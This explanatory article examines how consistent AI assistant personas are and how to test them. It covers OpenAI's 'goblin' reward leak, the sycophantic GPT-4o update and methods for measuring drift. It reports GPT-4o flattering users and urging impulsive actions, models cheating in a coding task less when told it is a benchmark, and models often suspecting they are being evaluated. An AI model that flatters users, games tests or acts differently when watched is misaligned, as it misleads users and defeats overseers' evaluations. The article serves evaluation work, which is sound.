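Here P(x) is the share of replies that show trait x. If a happy persona sounds happy in every reply, the entropy is 0, and if it sounds happy in half and sad in half, the entropy is 1. A few lapses raise the entropy quickly, to 0.47 if the persona sounds happy in nine replies out of ten. The table shows how consistently three of the models expressed the kind of trait they had been assigned.

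| Model | Happiness | Occupation | Personality | Political stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

Reusens and colleagues' scoring exaggerates the inconsistency of political personas, which appear to be the least consistent. It counted neutral replies as inconsistent, although many questions gave the model little reason to mention politics. For example, a model playing a conservative gardener could explain how to prune roses without mentioning politics and still be in character.

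Models had trouble playing careless, antagonistic or neurotic personalities, which the researchers attribute to a bias towards socially desirable answers. Post-training a model to be a helpful assistant would have the same effect. The shop could therefore expect a cheerful gardener persona to be more reliable than a grumpy one.

Assigning a model one trait also made it consistent in traits its persona didn't specify. When Llama 3.3 70B was given only an occupation, its happiness score was 0.05, which means its mood was about as consistent as when the persona specified one. Reusens and colleagues attribute such spillover to stereotypes and to the models' defaults.

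Consistency improved when the model had more context, but these conversations contained only two replies from the model. The result does not necessarily contradict the experiment by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, in which assigned characters faded over more than 100 rounds.

### How a "Nerdy" preset spread goblins

ChatGPT used to offer a preset called "Nerdy", whose system prompt described a playful, "unapologetically nerdy" mentor who didn't take weighty subjects too seriously. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the preset also affected users who hadn't chosen it, even though its prompt was never in their context.

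After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The words may still have been rare, since a rise from 4 to 11 mentions per million replies would also be 175%. The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI then traced it to the Nerdy preset, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Nerdy replies therefore used the word at about 78 times the rate of other replies.

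The system prompt explains only part of this. OpenAI had also trained its models with a reward for replies that suited the Nerdy preset. When the company compared replies to the same tasks, those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" earned a higher reward in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. OpenAI had not intended to reward mentions of creatures, which apparently counted as playful.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion with and without it. One would expect this if training had raised the logit of "goblin" by a similar amount everywhere. Adding 1.1 to a rare word's logit roughly triples its probability, whether it starts at one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand. The word would stay much more common in Nerdy replies but would also become more common in others.

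A feedback loop probably made the habit worse. OpenAI reuses some of its models' replies as training examples, so a word that becomes common in one round of training can appear in the examples for the next. The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples it had used for GPT-5.5, and too many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy preset, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without the preset.

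OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt of its coding agent, Codex.

OpenAI's account is persuasive because several kinds of evidence agree, although it describes no comparison with a model trained without the Nerdy reward. The goblin habit was also harmless and unusually easy to count. No word search would have found the problem if the same reward had made replies slightly more flippant or flattering. The case shows that training a shared model to perform a preset can affect users who never select it. A preset that exists only as a system prompt carries less of this risk, provided its replies don't end up in later training data.

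### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o changed ChatGPT's tone for nearly everyone. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, and over the weekend users noticed that the model praised almost anything. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*. The change went beyond tone, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

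OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage. This was quick but only partly fixed the problem. To undo the change completely, OpenAI had to replace the model with the previous version, which took about 24 hours from Monday.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

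For example, suppose a flattering reply scores 0.3 lower than a candid one on the main signal and 0.5 higher on user ratings. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, flattery loses by 0.14 overall. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, flattery wins by 0.02, and training starts to favour it even though neither signal has changed.

Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they had not been asked to check for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the positive results and later called that the wrong decision.

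The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to improve. A model that had learned to get a thumbs-up by flattering people would pass the trial. Users may also enjoy praise in a single reply and tire of it only after a week.

OpenAI promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression, and to announce subtle updates as well as large ones.

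### New models and automatic switching

The move to GPT-5 in August 2025 was a bigger change because OpenAI removed most users' access to GPT-4o at the same time. GPT-5 was reportedly colder and less flattering. Thousands of people protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option, then retired it from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026.

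With GPT-5, ChatGPT also began choosing between models automatically, so the model can change mid-conversation. In 2025, OpenAI began sending sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to its reasoning models. From 3 October, it instead sent them to an updated GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected automatic switching or a model without reasoning. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

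It makes sense to route these messages to whichever model handles distress best. But a user who had deliberately chosen GPT-4o could lose its familiar voice just after a painful confession. The user's message triggered a switch to a different model, and someone who didn't think to ask could easily conclude that the assistant had become distant because of what they had said.

Other automatic changes result from usage limits and model retirements. In March 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who had used up their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking. When it retired GPT-5.1 that month, it moved existing conversations to newer models, which then continued a history that another model had written. A later change reduced switching between models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reports that a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, now writes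 both quick and carefully reasoned replies for Plus and Pro subscribers, who previously switched between two.

The default tone changes often, even without a new model. OpenAI announced five updates to the style of its Instant models between January and May 2026. The January update made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and the next one, 19 days later, made it more measured. The second update applied to developers as well as ChatGPT users, so the shop could have been affected without changing anything itself.

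### How users react

Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each of two updates. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay, and in August 2025, ChatGPT moved to GPT-5. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika communities and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT ones. Some users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become "someone else". Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope".

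De Freitas notes that such phrases are not clinical assessments and that Reddit users are a self-selected group, probably with more heavy users than average. The percentages also depend on who decides to post. Suppose a ChatGPT community had 1,000 posts before the update, 200 of them negative. If unhappy users then wrote 394 posts and the other 800 stayed the same, the negative share would rise to 33% without any contented user changing their mind. For Replika, negative posts would have had to roughly quadruple, so the reaction there was probably stronger.

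Both updates changed more than tone. Replika removed a feature that people were paying for, and ChatGPT users lost access to a model as well as its tone. The study is good evidence that some people experience an update as losing someone, but we can't tell from it how common this is among users in general or how much of the sense of loss a colder tone alone would cause.

### Adapting to users or staying predictable

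The strongest argument for adaptation is that people want different things. OpenAI concluded after the GPT-4o episode that one default personality can't suit hundreds of millions of users, and Barlow liked the swearing but expected that others wouldn't. People also match one another's tone all the time, so an assistant that ignored every cue would be tiring to talk to.

Matching does the most harm when it extends from style to judgement. A customer who writes in slang gives the shop's assistant a reason to be informal, but not to agree that the fertiliser killed the tomatoes. The studies of memory suggest that models don't reliably separate style from judgement, although GPT-5.1's result suggests that they can. A predictable character also makes faults easier to notice. Barlow spotted the swearing at once because it didn't sound like ChatGPT, but when an assistant gradually agrees more with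 a user, that user sees nothing obvious to object to.

I would therefore let a model adapt its style to cues in the current conversation, but be much more wary of cues from stored memories, which the user can't see at the time. For larger changes, such as swearing, I would have the model ask first, since that takes only one sentence. A menu setting is better than a guess because the user can reverse it, though presets need watching too, as the goblins show.

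Updates pose a harder problem, because users' grief doesn't prove that the old persona was good for them. Some of the warmth that people missed in GPT-4o may have been the flattery that OpenAI was trying to reduce. De Freitas sees the danger in how much attachment to an AI exposes people to a company's decisions, not in the attachment itself. Advance notice and a period of access to the old model would reduce that danger without requiring the company to keep every persona forever. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users two weeks' notice and continued access before GPT-4o's final retirement in February 2026, but most had lost the model the previous August without any such access period.

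## How to test whether a persona holds

A proper test needs a definition of the persona, a range of conditions and enough replies under each one. If the garden shop's owner tried only a few questions after an update, the replies would probably all be friendly, even if the assistant were now curt with one customer in twenty or only late in long conversations.

### Deciding what must stay fixed

The owner should first write down which traits must never change. For example, the assistant might always have to admit to being an AI and give every customer the same answer about returns. Length, formality and humour can adapt to the customer. A few traits, such as gentleness, should adapt, so an assistant whose tone never changed would fail the test on those traits.

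Each trait needs a scoring rule that two people could apply with the same result. "Sounds friendly" is too vague, but "doesn't blame the customer for the problem" is specific enough. The traits scored should include faults as well as virtues. A company that scored only politeness would miss flattery. OpenAI missed it in GPT-4o because none of its release checks measured it.

The best test messages come from real customers. The owner can also write three versions of a message asking whether an opened bag of fertiliser can be returned: one in plain English, one in slang, and one that first mentions a bereavement. All three replies should give the same returns policy, but in different tones.

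### Crossing settings with contexts

The next step is to send each message several times under every combination of conditions. An owner testing two temperatures and two contexts, a fresh chat and one that already contains sixty messages, would have four combinations, or cells. The invented figures below are average warmth scores on a scale from 0 to 10, with standard deviations in brackets.

| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | Effect of raising T |
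|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh chat | 8.0 (0.5) | 7.9 (0.7) | −0.1 |
| After sixty messages | 7.8 (0.5) | 6.3 (2.7) | −1.5 |
| Effect of a long chat | −0.2 | −1.6 | |

The main effect of a condition is its average effect across both levels of the other condition. Here, raising the temperature lowers warmth by 0.8 points and a long chat lowers it by 0.9. The interaction is the difference between the two temperature effects, −1.5 − (−0.1) = −1.4, so raising the temperature lowers warmth much more in a long chat.

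Changing one thing at a time would miss this interaction, because it would never test a long chat at T = 1, the only condition with a serious problem. Compared with a fresh chat at T = 0.5, raising only the temperature to 1 lowers the score by 0.1 points, and using a long chat at the original temperature lowers it by 0.2. Adding the two losses predicts a score of 7.7 for a long chat at T = 1, but the actual score is 6.3.

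A long chat could slightly raise a real model's risk of producing an off-tone token. A low temperature could hide this effect, but at T = 1 the small risks would add up over a whole reply.

The large standard deviation in the bad cell shows that the quality of its replies varies widely. If three-quarters of them score about 7.8 and a quarter score about 1.8, the average is 6.3, but hardly any reply scores close to that. The owner should also count the replies below an agreed score, such as 5, because customers complain about individual replies.

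To measure run-to-run variation, the owner must compare replies to the same message. If the standard deviation covered all messages together, an assistant that rightly softened its tone for grieving customers would look erratic. The two sources of variation add up:

total variance = variance between the messages' averages + average variance among replies to one message

With only one reply per message, there is no way to tell the two apart.

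### How many replies to collect

If a fault occurs in a share p of replies, the chance that it appears in none of n independent replies is (1 − p)^n. When 5% of replies are off-tone, a test of one reply misses the fault 95% of the time, a test of ten misses it 60% of the time, and a test of 59 misses it about 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, 3/p replies give a 95% chance of catching at least one case, so testing for a fault that occurs in 1% of replies takes about 300.

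A search for rare faults should use many different messages, while measuring run-to-run variation requires several replies to each message. Suppose an assistant is off-tone in half its replies to a tenth of messages and never off-tone with the rest, so 5% of its replies are off-tone overall. One reply to each of 59 randomly chosen messages would miss the fault about 5% of the time. Fifty-nine replies to a single randomly chosen message would miss it 90% of the time, because nine in ten messages never trigger it.

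Detecting a change takes far more replies than detecting a fault. For an 80% chance of noticing that a rate has moved from p1 to p2, at the usual 5% significance level, each version of the assistant needs about:

n = 7.84 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 430 replies before the change and 430 after it. Measuring an interaction as precisely as a main effect takes four times as many replies if all four cells have the same spread, because an interaction is a difference between two differences.

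These formulas assume that the replies are independent, which is rarely quite true. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, deals with this by treating the question, not the reply, as the unit of evidence. Kaplan tested dispositions, such as whether a model turns down power that its task doesn't require, using 30 questions in six paraphrases each, and counted them as 30 independent items rather than 180.

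Kaplan also ran what the paper calls a null test, in which each version of a model answers everything twice. The true difference between the two runs is zero, but they typically differed by about 3 percentage points on this disposition. A shop owner who skipped this step might blame an update for a change of that size. The LLM judge accounted for only 2–16% of the variability in a comparison. Most of the rest came from the models' own randomness, so more questions would have helped more than a better judge.

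When an owner scores several traits, the largest change is usually partly due to luck, so the owner should retest the trait that moved most, using new messages. Kaplan's preliminary run covered seven dispositions. After harmful training, the share of good answers on one of them fell by about 18 points, but on newly written questions the drop was 12 points.

### Twenty replies to every request

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested how sampling settings alone affect models' replies to harmful requests. The experiment gave 876 requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, with five random seeds at each temperature, for 70,080 replies in all. An LLM judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance.

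Larsen's Safety Stability Index is the share of a request's replies that have the most common label:

SSI = (number of replies with the most common label) / (total number of replies)

If 14 of 20 replies refuse, four help partly and two comply, the index is 0.7. Larsen counts anything below 0.8 as unstable. A request "flips" if its replies don't all have the same label.

| Model | Flips, all 20 replies | Unstable | Flips, five replies at T = 0 | Flips, five replies at T = 1 |
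|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 6.7% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 10.4% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

The flip rates of 18–28% are less serious than they seem, because a request counts as flipped if just one of its twenty replies gets a different label. A request with a 5% chance of an unusual label on each reply would flip in 64% of twenty-reply tests and 23% of five-reply tests. Flip rates are therefore not comparable between tests that use different numbers of replies per request.

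Temperature had a real but small effect. The average index at a single temperature fell from 0.977 at T = 0 to 0.942 at T = 1. Kendall's W, which measures from 0 to 1 how consistently stability varied with temperature across requests, was only 0.038. The result was highly significant (p < 0.001) mainly because the test covered 3,504 combinations of model and request. Most requests got a refusal at every temperature, and instability was concentrated in unclear cases. For Llama 3.1 8B, requests about copyrighted text had an average index of 0.57, while requests about self-harm averaged 0.99. The shop's messages should likewise include some where the right tone is debatable.

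Some flips came from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to 154 of the requests, yet the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave mixed labels to nine of those sets. For Llama, this happened with only one of 643 sets. Using Llama 3.1 70B as the judge raised Llama 3.1 8B's overall flip rate from 27.3% to 32%, even though the replies were the same. Counting partial help as refusal cut the average flip rate across the four models from 24.9% to 11.4%.

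Larsen then used the Llama judge to measure how often a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B had the same label as the majority of five replies. The rate was 98.7% under greedy decoding and 90.3% at T = 1. These figures slightly overstate the model's consistency because the single reply is one of the five. A model that refused or complied at random, with equal odds, would match the majority of its group of five 69% of the time, but would match a fresh reply only half the time.

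Larsen concludes that one reply per request isn't enough for a reliable safety test. That is right for judging individual requests, but less so for estimating a model's overall refusal rate. With 876 requests and an 83% refusal rate, random sampling adds a standard error of at most about 1.3 percentage points. Even replies that all match the majority label can miss a fault. If four replies to a request refuse and one gives dangerous help, the majority label is "refusal", and three or four further samples may well match it.

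The study measured refusals, not tone, and it tested small models with no system prompt or earlier conversation. The index would also work for tone labels such as warm, neutral and curt, but it ignores which label is most common, so an assistant that was curt every time would get a perfect score of 1.

### Five ways to score a reply

No single scoring method suits every trait.

| Method | What it measures | What it misses |
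|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | How the model describes itself | Whether its replies match the description |
| LLM judge | Any trait that a rubric can describe | Whatever the judge misreads or favours |
| Word counts | Exact features, such as greetings | Sarcasm, and habits nobody thought to count |
| Embedding distance | How far the content of an answer has moved | Whether the movement is good or bad |
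| Internal activations | The model's state as it reads or writes | Whether that state affects the reply |

A personality questionnaire gives noisy results when it is given only once. *PTCBENCH* (2026) measured the reliability of personality scores with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation that isn't measurement noise. For its least repeatable model, from the GPT-4o family, the correlation was 0.67 for a single questionnaire and 0.91 for an average of several. Adding a situation to the prompt lowered these to 0.64 and 0.85. Averaging helps researchers measure a model's typical personality, but it removes the run-to-run variation that a customer would see.

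A model's self-description can agree fairly well with its behaviour when the persona is in the prompt. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had models play a variety of people. In character, the models rated themselves on six traits, chose what to do in 30 situations and answered 18 open questions. On three datasets, the self-ratings had average correlations of 0.69 to 0.80 with the choices and 0.59 to 0.71 with an LLM judge's scores for the open answers.

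A correlation ignores any constant gap between a model's self-ratings and its behaviour. If a model rates itself 5, 4 and 3 on three traits and its behaviour scores 3, 2 and 1, the correlation is 1. Lin's concordance coefficient, which penalises such gaps, is 0.25. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the concordance coefficient averaged only 0.42 to 0.59 for the open answers. Telling very different characters apart is also easier than noticing that one shop assistant has become slightly colder.

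Counting words takes the least effort of any method and gives the same result every time. It works well for a known habit, such as ChatGPT's mentions of goblins. But it can miss sarcasm, as in "Brilliant, another dead plant," which contains a word of praise and no insults. A drop in exclamation marks is also ambiguous, because the assistant may have become colder or customers may have brought it sadder problems.

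Embedding distance needs no list of words. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, which one can treat as an arrow, and texts with similar meanings have arrows that point in similar directions. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, asked simulated clients about their concerns, emotions and motivations before a conversation and again at intervals during it. They defined drift at turn t as:

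drift = 1 − cos(E(A_0), E(A_t))

Here A_0 is the first answer, A_t is the later one, E is the embedding, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. If the embeddings are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the cosine is 0.8 and the drift is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

Luo and Laban used this measure to test a different way of presenting conversations to models. Normally, each model receives a transcript with fixed role labels. They instead labeled the transcript separately for each model, marking its own lines as its own and the rest as its partner's. With GPT-4o-mini in both roles, this lowered drift by 0.024 to 0.042. The largest reduction, for emotions, was a substantial 0.75 standard deviations.

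The measure doesn't distinguish deterioration from a justified change, such as an anxious client feeling better after good advice. It may also fail to detect changes in tone, since a warm and a curt explanation of the returns policy mean much the same thing. At temperatures above 0, two answers to the same question would differ even if both were given before the conversation. Subtracting the average distance between such pairs from the measured drift would give a better estimate of the conversation's effect.

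Reading internal activations can reveal a change that does not show in the replies. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a version trained only on good advice. When the models reasoned before answering, their scores on the disposition to turn down unneeded power differed by a negligible 1.2 points. With reasoning off, the model trained on harmful advice scored 30 points lower. Its activations had also shifted, but Kaplan read them with reasoning off, so it is unsurprising that they matched the answers given in that mode.

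A monitor based on activations, such as one that tracks the Assistant Axis, would therefore have detected the change. It would also have flagged a model whose replies looked normal when reasoning was on.

### When judges disagree

LLM judges do most of the scoring in this field, and their agreement with people varies. In *PERSONA* (2026), judges' ratings of personality traits correlated with the consensus of human experts at above 0.87. As with the questionnaires, a judge could rate everything a point too high and still have a high correlation.

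A judge can also be consistently wrong. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tests consistency and correctness separately by having two small judges score every response three times and nine people score the same responses. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) has judges repeat the same comparison 50 times, which can measure how often they contradict themselves but not whether they are right.

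Even an accurate judge can badly distort the rate of a rare fault. Suppose a judge correctly flags 90% of curt replies but also flags 3% of the others. If 5% of replies are really curt, the judge will flag about 7.4%, and nearly four in ten of its flags will be wrong. If the owner knows both error rates, the correction is simple:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

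This gives (0.0735 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.05.

Kaplan argues that a judge's biases mostly cancel when one compares a model before and after a change. In the example, if the true rate doubled to 10%, the flagged rate would rise by 4.35 points, close to the true rise of 5. But the biases cancel only if the judge makes the same errors in both conditions.

*SPASM* shows what can happen when a persona doesn't hold. Luo and Laban also checked for "echoing", where one speaker slips into the other's role. They compared an LLM judge with human annotators before and after the change to the role labels.

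| Client / responder | Usual labels: judge | Usual labels: people | New labels: judge | New labels: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini / GPT-4o-mini | 76% | 82% | 7.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini / DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64% | 63% | 24% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 / GPT-4o-mini | 4% | 12% | 7% | 0% |

In the last row, the judge's figures suggest that the new labels made echoing slightly more common, while the annotators' figures suggest that the labels eliminated it. The judge missed real cases under the usual labels and flagged false ones under the new labels. The 12% represents only about six conversations, since the annotators saw just 50 per pairing with the usual labels, but the judge's false alarms appeared in every pairing.

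The shop's owner should therefore have people score a sample of replies from every cell, without telling them which cell each came from. Checking the judge only on fresh chats would not reveal its errors on long ones.

### Simulated customers

Another model can play the customers too, but the simulated customer may drift, and its behaviour depends on the assistant it talks to. Luo and Laban embedded everything the client wrote in each conversation and compared conversations in which it played the same person. When GPT-4o-mini played the client, the average distance between these conversations was 0.09 with another GPT-4o-mini as the responder and 0.34 with DeepSeek-V3.2. So an owner who tests two assistants with the same simulated customer would, to some extent, be testing them on different customers.

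Simulated people may not be varied in the right way either. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, had six models answer two US surveys as people with given ages, incomes and so on. They measured how far real respondents were from the nearest simulated one, scaled so that another sample of real people would score 1. On the World Values Survey, the models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. Drawing each answer at random, in the proportions real people gave, did better, scoring 1.16.

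A simulated crowd could therefore contain the right shares of angry customers and brief ones, but too few who are polite, brief and persistent all at once. Because this evidence comes from surveys rather than conversations, it is a reason for caution but doesn't show how large the problem is when simulated customers talk to an assistant. Using messages from real customers avoids the problem, although a fixed script of them can't react to what the assistant says.

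### Models that suspect a test

A test is less informative if the model behaves differently because it has recognised the test. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), a model playing a sceptical character remarked that it was going through a "lightning round" of scenarios. Its replies grew more suspicious as the questions continued in one long conversation, so the researchers switched to a fresh session for each question. Fresh sessions don't suit a test of persona drift, which needs a long conversation. Snapshot-then-probe keeps the long conversation but asks a single question in a copy that is then discarded, which limits the clues that it is a test.

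Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. In one pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Counts based on what models write can understate how often this happens, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) treats its own rates as lower bounds. The Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening.

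Knowing that a model suspects it is being tested doesn't tell us how much its behaviour changes. cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 on this point in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. A judge with access to the model's internal states concluded that test awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, but Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

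An experiment can measure the effect directly by adding a cue that the model is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a coding environment that tempted it to cheat. Telling the model in one line that the environment was part of a benchmark cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work, which peralice calls very tentative, concerns cheating rather than tone. In two small models, Kaplan found no less drift on the questions that looked most like tests than on the others.

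The shop's owner could add a line saying "this is a test" to half the test messages and compare the tone of the replies. A large difference would be a clear warning, but a small one would be hard to interpret, because the model may already respond to nearly every run as if it were a test. A better check would be to compare test replies with a sample of real conversations, scored in the same way. The owner has access to those conversations, though outside researchers usually don't.

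### Testing when the provider fixes the settings

Outsiders cannot set the temperature on most of the leading commercial models, so they cannot test how it affects the persona. They can still repeat each message at the setting customers get, and vary the system prompt, the length of the conversation and the customer's manner. Kumagae and Kaneko did much the same with the commercial models in their study, leaving the sampling settings at the vendors' defaults and choosing only the reasoning effort.

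The grid should include reasoning effort, because Kaplan's Qwen model looked normal with reasoning on and very different with it off. A company that tests its assistant at high effort and then lowers the effort to save money hasn't tested the version its customers will use. If a model always reasons, the tester can compare only the effort levels the provider offers.

When the settings are fixed, a change in tone is easier to detect than to explain. If replies became more varied after an update but no colder in tone on average, the cause could be a higher temperature or retraining that spread the model's probabilities more evenly. An outsider who can't see those probabilities can't tell which. Experiments on open-weight models can show which explanations are possible, but not which one applies to a closed model.

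For regular monitoring, an outsider can run the whole test twice on the first day to measure the noise, then repeat it on a schedule. The test should go through the same product that customers use, because a chat app may add its own system prompt and stored memories, which the provider's API leaves out. Saving every reply also helps, because the judge is usually a commercial model that its provider may update too. Rescoring the old replies after an update will show whether the assistant has changed or only the judge.
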